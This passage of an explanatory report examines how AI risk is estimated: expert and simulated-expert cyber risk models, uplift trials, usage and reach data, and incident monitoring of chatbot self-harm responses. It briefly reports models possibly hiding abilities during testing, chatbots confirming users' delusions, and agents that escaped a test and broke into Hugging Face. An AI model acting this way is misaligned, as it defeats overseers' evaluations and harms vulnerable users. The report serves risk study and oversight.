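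The expected loss fell in the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the way they stated their ranges. For quantities, the method uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the baseline for a quantity has a lowest value of 2, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 108, which gives a mean of 25. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 but gives a narrow, symmetrical range of 5 to 19. The mean drops to 12, so the estimated risk roughly halves, even though the higher best guess implies that AI helps the attacker. Murray and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in their results.

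They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That seems right, since eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, and in the one case that allowed a comparison, the simulated experts' total was much lower than the humans'.

Simulated experts do better on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of simulated experts estimate an AI agent's success rate on a cyber benchmark from other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. However, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This matters because a risk model's simulation builds its final range from ranges like these. Predicting a benchmark score is much easier to check, and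 probably easier to do, than predicting how many criminals will adopt a tool.

### Replacing guesses with trials

An uplift study measures the effect of AI directly by comparing the results of people who attempt a task with AI and people who attempt it without. In the invoice example, volunteers could write fake invoices for a mock company whose staff have agreed to take part.

Suppose the staff believe 10% of 1,000 invoices written without AI and 18% of 1,000 written with it. The evaluator can replace the experts' range of 10% to 40% with a measured 18%, plus or minus about two percentage points. The estimated annual loss becomes $3.6 million, with a range of roughly $1.8 million to $7.3 million. With only 100 invoices in each group, the same percentages could arise even if AI had no effect.

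Nearly all the remaining range comes from uncertainty about the number of attempts. A trial like this can't measure that number, because testing volunteers doesn't reveal how many criminals will take up invoice fraud once it gets easier. Trials are therefore best at replacing the estimates the nine experts disagreed about least. Murray and colleagues add that trials are expensive, that nobody can run a realistic one with elite state hackers, and that a trial covers only AI that already exists, so experts still have to extrapolate to stronger models.

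Trials can also test the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues hope to publish their models' predictions before an uplift study begins and then compare them with its results. A good match would support only the stages of the model that the study covers.

### Where 22 experts disagreed

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare SaferAI's approach with one that starts from a risk threshold. Developers of each approach helped write the comparison.

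The threshold approach comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a white paper that criticises the limits AI companies set for themselves. Many of these limits depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and they treat a model as either risky or safe, with no probabilities. The white paper suggests using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a model will push cyber risk past a stated limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. The variables might include the quality of AI-written attack code and the strength of the target's defences. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

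SaferAI's models also use Bayesian networks for their arithmetic, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they are meant to represent. SaferAI follows one attack at a time and estimates the loss in dollars, which helps a defender find the stage where a safeguard would do the most good. The threshold approach represents the wider system, including defences, and is designed to answer a particular question, such as whether to pause a release. Its networks can quickly become unmanageable, because a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers who change their tactics when defenders respond to them.

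Workshop participants disagreed about how much detail a model needs. A detailed model can represent more of the ways one stage affects another, but several participants doubted that the available data justified the extra complexity. When the inputs are poor, more detail can make an estimate look precise without making it more accurate.

Participants also disagreed about simulated experts. Some objected that there was too little evidence that they work, while others wanted to test them as substitutes for human experts because so few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since AI models would be estimating the risks of AI models.

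Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update regardless of schedule. They also did not settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. They agreed more widely that the field needs several models. Two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

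### Updating the estimate while a system runs

Banerjee and Raju's proposal, CENTRY, would revise a risk estimate continually after a system's release. Banerjee and Raju describe a repeating cycle in which a monitor predicts how the system will behave, measures the difference between the prediction and what happens, infers what could explain the difference, and updates its beliefs. The possible explanations fall into three groups: the system's data, its hardware and its model. The monitor tries to keep their combined risk within a budget *B*:

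R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model) ≤ *B*

If the estimated risk is too high, CENTRY changes how the system uses the component that seems responsible.

Banerjee and Raju prove that the method keeps risk within the budget under certain assumptions. But the monitor never measures risk directly, so someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is and how large a budget is acceptable. The formula also leaves out the application, human oversight and external tools. Banerjee and Raju call it a first approximation and say that others could add terms for these. For a general-purpose model, the formula would need a term for the application.

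### When one model has thousands of uses

The first difficulty is the number of scenarios. At 50 estimates per scenario, each expert would have to make 28,000 estimates to cover all 560 cyber combinations, and other risks, such as biological weapons or bad medical advice, would require more. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They also do not claim that their method works for harms such as bias, which often have no attacker and no clear sequence of steps.

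Experts can also estimate each risk as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, participants estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. This approach covers many more risks, but a single estimate gives critics less to check than a model that breaks the risk into stages.

Errors in the estimates for different scenarios can share a cause. If a model hides its abilities during testing, or the testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Suppose an evaluator adds up the estimated losses from ten scenarios, each $10 million with a typical error of $5 million. The typical error in the $100 million total is about $16 million if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but $50 million if they all come from one mistake about the model's abilities.

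Factors within a scenario can also be correlated, as in the invoice example. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the factors are independent. Dropping that assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Estimating the correlations also adds uncertainty.

A Bayesian network can allow for scenarios that nobody imagined by including a "leak" term, which gives some probability to unlisted routes, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for everything else. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. Many of the workshop's participants therefore saw current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk. The estimates are lower bounds only if the risk from the listed scenarios isn't overestimated. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't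 improve their defences in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up, so the totals could be too low or too high.

Supporters of risk models can reply that explicit assumptions can be corrected. Anyone who decides to release an AI model is already making a judgement about likelihood and harm, and a risk model lets other people check that judgement for mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts, one of the simulated estimates differed systematically from the human panel's. The written reasoning, which a bare rating of "moderate risk" would not include, showed that the question had been ambiguous about what to take as given. A clearer version produced consistent estimates.

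Real losses can also provide a check. If the invoice model predicts a fourfold rise and banks see no change, at least one factor is probably wrong. It may be hard to tell which, because AI and defences both change quickly. Checking the listed factors also won't reveal a scenario missing from the model.

Some conclusions hold even when the estimates in a risk model are poor. Suppose that phoning the supplier before paying into a new bank account halves the share of fake invoices that get paid. If the other factors stay the same, this check halves the estimated loss whether criminals make 10,000 attempts a year or 40,000.

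## What usage data show about reach and exposure

The ransomware panel had to guess how many criminals would use an AI model. Ordinary use is easier to measure because it leaves records. To work out the exposure for each use, an evaluator needs to know how many people use the model, for which tasks, in which modalities and through which products. The total number of users is not enough, because ten million users may include only a few thousand who ask about insulin doses, and a wrong answer about a dose is more dangerous in a general chatbot than in an app for nurses.

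### How EU law counts users

The EU AI Act treats wide use as evidence of systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, sets out the legal criteria. Two of the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII concern users. The first is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no threshold. The Commission considers both numbers along with other criteria, so neither alone determines a model's classification.

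The business criterion is a crude guide to how many people a model reaches. A tutoring company with five million pupils and a bakery that uses the model to write its menu each count as one business user. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, counts individual people instead. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, its strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the Union. They also object to the AI Act tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because an older model could discriminate on a large scale if enough employers used it.

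### Small biases in millions of conversations

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the model wrote or whose email it sorts into the spam folder.

One danger comes from ordinary use and requires neither an attacker nor an especially capable model. A chatbot affects what information its users see and how that information is framed. It might lean towards one side of a political question, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or treat American customs as the norm. Each conversation changes very little, but the changes add up across many conversations.

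If a chatbot's slant changes the vote of 1 in every 500 people who ask it about a referendum, it changes 20 votes when 10,000 people ask and 40,000 when 20 million ask. A bias test would give the model the same score in both cases. The changes add up because the slant pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas random errors would push voters in different directions and mostly cancel out.

Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already present. They do not measure how much models shift people's beliefs, so they base their case on the huge number of users and a plausible mechanism.

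The definition excludes critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance, where a model may have few users but a great deal depends on it. It also excludes people whom a model affects without their using it, because including them would count nearly every internet user and make the number useless to a regulator. These exclusions are sensible for a legal threshold, but not for estimating harm. If 50 loan officers use a model to screen two million applications, the definition gives the model a reach of 50 because it does not count the applicants.

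### Four ways to count them

| Method | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User interfaces | Accounts, or IP addresses if there is no registration, that send more than *N* requests in a month | One person may use several IP addresses |
| Programming interfaces (APIs) | Accounts that send more than *N* requests in a month | One account may be an app with millions of users |
| Public information | Downloads, GitHub stars, web searches, news coverage | It measures popularity, and some of it is easy to manipulate |
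| Surveys | The models people say they use | Few people know which model version they are using |

Röttger and colleagues reject public information and surveys. They propose instead that companies should report how many monthly users they have for each general-purpose model, and that a regulator should add up the counts. The requirement would apply to every company that serves such models to more than a set number of users, including companies that build a model into their own products. This would partly solve the problem that an API's operator cannot see the users of apps built on it, because the apps' makers would report those users.

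Röttger and colleagues suggest two deliberately rough thresholds. A company would have to report once it had thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count as a factor in a model's systemic risk once the model had millions of users across all companies. They can't be more precise because nobody has the necessary figures, so they recommend collecting reports for several months before setting exact numbers. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the regulator to demand such reports.

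The first threshold could hide a model whose use is spread across many small products. If 5,000 products with 900 users each ran on one model, and companies reported only above 1,000 users, the count would omit 4.5 million users, and the API's operator would report just 5,000 customers. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, in which case the loss would be small. They also expect little double counting, though someone who uses the same model in a search engine, an office program and a bank's help desk would be counted three times.

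Exposure can grow while reach stays the same, so even a perfect count of people would not measure exposure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at first. It also reports that these users have doubled the number of distinct tasks they have tried, but that count is cumulative, so it cannot fall.

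### What people use models for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI uses a language model to classify samples of messages by what users ask for, so that its researchers do not read them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises the results for June 2025. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) classifies conversations with Claude by what they produce, such as an explanation or a report. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

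*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, which organisations buy for their staff. The paper looks at each organisation six months after it joined. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* separates business customers' chats from their use of agents.

OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models, so it can compare use across developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic.

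| Service | Sample | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | Messages, June 2025 | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24%; programming only 4.2% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Conversations, spring 2026 | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%; code and technical work about a sixth |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations | Writing, communication and bringing information together |
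| OpenAI's agents, business customers | Part of a sample of over 10 million messages, 2026 | Coding and operating systems or other agents, nearly 75% together |
| OpenRouter | About 0.25% of prompts, from May 2025 | Programming and roleplay both prominent |

Consumers mostly want advice and facts, while businesses mostly want text and, when they use agents, code. Gizmodo reported that the share of individual ChatGPT messages about work fell from 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025. The likely harms differ accordingly. A consumer may follow bad medical advice, whereas a company is more likely to end up with insecure software or a deleted file.

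People also supervise the model differently across products. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produces a blog post involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contains a single human prompt. With only one prompt, the person has far fewer chances to notice a mistake along the way.

Exposure also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. Personal use of Claude chat and Cowork rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems, emotional difficulties and investments. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one ordinary week would badly underestimate how many people a fault in tax advice could affect.

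Figures on modality are scarcer. OpenAI puts "multimedia" at 7.8% of individual ChatGPT messages in the second quarter of 2026, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Multimedia is a category of task that covers creating and analysing images, and generating or finding other media. If someone sends a photo of a rash and asks how to treat it, the classifier may well label the message as health. The 7.8% therefore doesn't measure the share of messages that contain something other than text. That share is needed to weight the results of a parallel test.

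### Problems with the task shares

Task shares depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Among work-related Claude conversations, Anthropic found that building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation about a fifth as many. If a service handled equal numbers of both, app-building would account for about 94% of the tokens. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, generated 64% of business customers' output tokens in June 2026, but Codex's share of the occasions for harm may differ. Conversations are the better unit for measuring exposure to bad advice, and an agent's individual actions are probably the better unit for measuring exposure to file deletion.

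The usage categories come from research on the economy, so they often don't match the risks. OpenAI has a single label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which groups questions about insulin doses with questions about skincare routines. Categories also differ between companies. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic grouped conversations by detailed job tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI matched them to broader work activities.

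Classifiers also make mistakes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use scored 0.82 on 194 hand-labelled conversations. The one that judged what the user was trying to do scored only 0.55. Its "expressing" label should include conversations where people mainly share their feelings, but only 35% of the conversations given that label belonged there, so an evaluator who used it to count emotional conversations would mostly count other kinds.

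OpenRouter's labels are based on prompts from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people with sensitive uses are presumably less likely to agree. The classifier also reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in some apps may contain only the app maker's instructions.

All these figures go out of date quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise produced about seven times as many tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Among organisations that had already joined by June 2025, the increase was nearly fourfold.

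### Harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Developers can also search real conversations for signs of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

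A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild on this scale, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Rates also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and under 1% of those about software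 development.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs. The estimate assumes that people use that chatbot the way they use Claude. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, but programming was only 4.2% of individual ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of moderate or severe cases is 0.5% for software and 3% for everything else. The overall rate is then 2.0% if software makes up 40% of conversations and 2.9% if it makes up 4%, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

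The 0.076% rate of severe ratings represents roughly 1,140 conversations, so sampling error is only about 6% of the estimate in either direction. Classifier error is a much bigger concern. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this measure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the published figure. The first step also caused errors in the other direction by losing about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

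Because a conversation with the potential for harm may do none, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't come back to say so. That is likely if the classifier produced few false positives.

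User ratings would not have found these cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. A developer that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore mistake some of this harm for good service. (OpenAI's estimates for conversations about self-harm appear in the next section.)

### Who can see which part of use

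A developer that hosts its own model can record requests and replies, but it rarely learns what happened afterwards. For example, if a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a medicine and they become ill, the developer may have a record of the reply, but only a doctor knows about the illness.

A tutoring company that builds on the model has less data, but it knows its pupils' ages and may know their exam results. It can't tell whether a fault in its AI tutor also affects a health app that uses the same model.

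Application makers often get access to a model through another company rather than directly from its developer. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, sells access to Claude, and Anthropic's API figures cover only the traffic that comes to Anthropic directly. Incomplete coverage matters more as use shifts between products. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that coding was continuing to move from its chat product to automated work through its API. A study of chats alone would therefore show coding declining even if total use were growing.

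Neither of them covers the use of downloaded open weights on people's own machines, but OpenRouter's records help a little because they include requests to hosted copies of open models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, gives a share of 69.1% for one week in 2026, counting only traffic that names a model. OpenRouter's customers go there to choose between models, so open models' share elsewhere may be quite different.

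Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, reasoning that they are too few to affect a count in the millions. That is reasonable for political slant, where the harm depends on how many people are exposed, but it would be a serious omission for weapons. One person with an altered copy could be enough to cause harm, and someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs.

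### What privacy protection costs

Recording more of what people say to chatbots would reveal more about exposure, but people discuss private matters such as their illnesses, marriages and debts. Developers therefore have good reasons not to publish or even read much of what people say. Their privacy safeguards also remove some of the evidence about risk.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a sample that excludes users who say they are under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. The data therefore provide no information about teenagers and probably omit many of the people who misused the model. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not trace a belief that grew over several weeks of separate chats.

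OpenAI also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can work out whether they include a particular message. The noise matters little for writing or practical guidance, which account for thousands of messages in the sample. Rare uses are harder to measure, even without the noise. OpenAI began its public dataset with 100,000 messages a month. If 1 message in 10,000 concerns some dangerous topic, the sample will contain about 10 of them, and chance alone could make that 4 one month and 17 the next. Ten messages are also too few to break down usefully by country or age.

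Monitoring for misuse involves a similar conflict, because someone can spread a harmful project over several sessions that each look innocent. Detecting this requires connecting the sessions, which normally means storing them. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026), Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, while OpenAI has previewed an automated system that looks for abuse across related sessions without showing OpenAI staff the customers' prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI's approach would protect privacy better, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check what the system misses.

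OpenAI could publish some useful numbers with almost no loss of privacy. Its classifier already has separate labels for recipes and for products people might buy. With another label for medication doses and a larger sample, OpenAI could publish a monthly worldwide total of questions to ChatGPT about how much of a drug to take, so health regulators would no longer have to guess how often people ask them.

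## What incident reports show once use is counted

A monthly total of questions about drug doses would show how often a chatbot's mistake could hurt someone. To find out how often one does, regulators also need reports of harm, and a count of reports is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million questions about doses in a year, 1 answer in 100,000 leads to an injury, and victims report 1 injury in 10. There would be 100 injuries and 10 reports. If there are 30 reports the next year, use may have tripled, the answers may have become three times as dangerous, or a news story may have prompted more victims to come forward. The answers could even have become safer, because there would also be 30 reports if use grew tenfold, the injury rate per answer halved, and victims reported 6% of injuries.

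*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) try to separate the three factors. Three researchers worked on both, so the papers are not independent of each other.

### How an event gets into a database

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database has an entry that groups stories about the attack from the Guardian, Reuters and Wired. Most of its entries start when a volunteer submits a news article, and human editors then decide whether it describes a new incident. By spring 2026 the database had 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of submissions, so its coverage depends a good deal on what those people read.

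The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked. It groups articles in a four-day window, so a death and the lawsuit over it months later can appear as two incidents. It also picks up stories about trends rather than particular events.

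Before an event reaches either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and disclose it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the remaining harms got through each of these six stages, 1 in 64 would end up in the database. An American chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear.

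Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against better records for one technology, driverless cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, and to report each year how far the cars drove. The correlation between the database's monthly counts and the state's was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most. Part of the mismatch may be because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But few AI products get as much press as driverless cars, so there is little reason to expect a closer match for chatbots.

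### A question with four parts

Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst define exactly what to count. A monitoring question has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. An example is "Among adults in France (subject) who ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to take (opportunity), how many take a harmful dose as a result (risk event) per year (timeframe)?" The subject can also be conversations, vehicles or companies. Changing "adults" to "teenagers" changes the question and may change the answer.

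The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

News-based databases usually provide only a lower bound on harm. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the trends in harm and exposure together determine which of four trajectories applies.

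| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate the causes urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the smaller group that is still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what is already working |

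Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a source always captures 5% of cases, its totals are a twentieth of the true figures in both years, but the trend is right. The comparison fails when the captured share changes, for instance after a famous lawsuit.

Driverless cars are again the clearest example. US regulators recorded 537 incidents involving them in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. A headline saying that incidents had nearly doubled would be accurate, but readers might well conclude that the cars were getting worse.

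### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case concerns a general-purpose technology, the chatbot. They ask how many conversations per year involve a US user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them.

The databases are of little help. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 are individual cases. The rest are safety tests and general reports. When a language model counted the harmful conversations behind each entry, the total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 total is so high because two of the general reports concern very large numbers of users. The OECD monitor has 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories leaves one for 2024 and three for 2025. Depending on how one counts,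 the increase is threefold, sixfold or at least five-thousandfold.

So Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates from usage data:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US.
2. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI services gives the US users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
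3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every service and every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI's test results suggest that ChatGPT's default model responded inadequately in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

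| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of responses that were inadequate | 60% | 33% |

Conversations tripled and the rate nearly halved, so the trajectory is "mitigating", although the number of inadequate responses rose by two-thirds.

On the same inputs, and assuming that the number of users grew steadily, inadequate responses rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. The annual totals don't show this reversal. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

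### How far to trust the inputs

The number of users hardly affects the rate, because the same conversations are in both the numerator and the denominator. The 33% is an average of the 60%, 20% and 8% in the last step, weighted by how many conversations took place in each part of 2025. The fall therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI selected difficult conversations for these tests because models were likely to respond badly to them. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 60% figure and the estimate of millions of inadequate responses are therefore probably much too high.

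If the tests exaggerate the failure rate by the same factor for every model, the trend still holds. Between August and October 2025, the failure rate in OpenAI's automated tests fell from 23% to 9%. That drop of about 61% is close to the 65% drop OpenAI estimates in real traffic, which gives the assumption some support. The comparison with the older model, GPT-4o, supports the assumption less well. Clinicians who graded responses to challenging conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, but the inputs above assume 87% fewer. With the clinicians' figure, the annual rate would have fallen by 19% to 29% instead of 45%, depending on how good the August model was. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

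The 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI published it in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to all of 2024 and 2025. In a survey they cite, the share of US adults who used chatbots for health information doubled between those years. If people also became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot, exposure more than tripled and the total number of inadequate responses grew faster too, though the rate would stay much the same.

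These figures also depend on the assumption that other services resemble ChatGPT. That assumption has mattered more each year, as ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the period. By May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini. If the other services had 40% of users from August 2025 and never improved on the 60% failure rate, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 44% and the total would be over 5 million. That would still be an improvement on 2024, but a much smaller one.

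An average over all users could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. Many teenagers use apps with invented characters that tend to agree with the user. The largest, Character AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these apps.

### What the 58.6% means

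Mengesha and colleagues give each of the four totals an uncertainty factor *u*, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. The factor is 2 for the harm totals and 1.5 for the exposure totals, so the 95% range for the 4 million inadequate responses in 2025 is 2 to 8 million. They then use a computer to draw many sets of four values and sort each set into a trajectory, or into "unclassifiable" if either trend is within about 5% of flat.

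The published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. It would be easy to read the first as the probability that the rate fell while use rose. In fact, with the rounded totals, about 82% of the draws are mitigating and 14% are escalating. The method then reduces the classifiable share to

|P(exposure up) − P(exposure down)| × |P(rate up) − P(rate down)|

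The first factor is almost 1, because exposure rises in nearly every draw. The second is about 0.69 (0.82 − 0.14, calculated before rounding). So the trajectories share roughly 69% of the weight, in the same proportions as before, and the rest goes to "unclassifiable". The adjustment is deliberately cautious, since a trend that is equally likely to be up or down should not count as knowledge.

However, the uncertainty factors are rough judgements, and the computer draws the four totals independently even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. The failure rates are the most important source of uncertainty. If the clinicians' comparison replaces the test results and the factors stay the same, "unclassifiable" gets between 55% and 72% of the weight. "Mitigating" is still the best guess, but the published weights overstate the evidence for it.

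Deliberate harm is even harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues found that recorded data breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects changes in who supplied the data. Nobody counts failed cyberattacks, so exposure is also unknown, and the researchers gave no classification. Experts who estimate the number of attackers for a risk model have the same gap in their evidence.

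### A model from public health

In an April 2026 paper, Abraham and colleagues treat incident reports the way health agencies treat reports of disease. They follow monthly counts over several years and make three corrections.

The first is for delay. Reports of driverless-car incidents entered the record an average of 170 days after the event, so recent months always look too quiet. If past experience shows that only 60% of events are on record after four months, a count of 12 becomes an estimate of 20. (These numbers are illustrative.)

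The second correction is for exposure, which for cars is measured by autonomous miles driven in California. No such figure exists for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people), so the researchers count the stars that programmers have given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halve each star's weight every two years. The third correction uses Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for surges in media attention.

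The corrected series then falls into one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm continues at a steady level.

For cars, the raw counts were roughly flat and incidents per mile declined, though a decline of this size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the counts. When they assigned phases separately from the news-based database and from California's mandatory reports, the two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They decided that no formula could assign phases from the database by itself and that a panel of experts should do it, with the statistics as one input.

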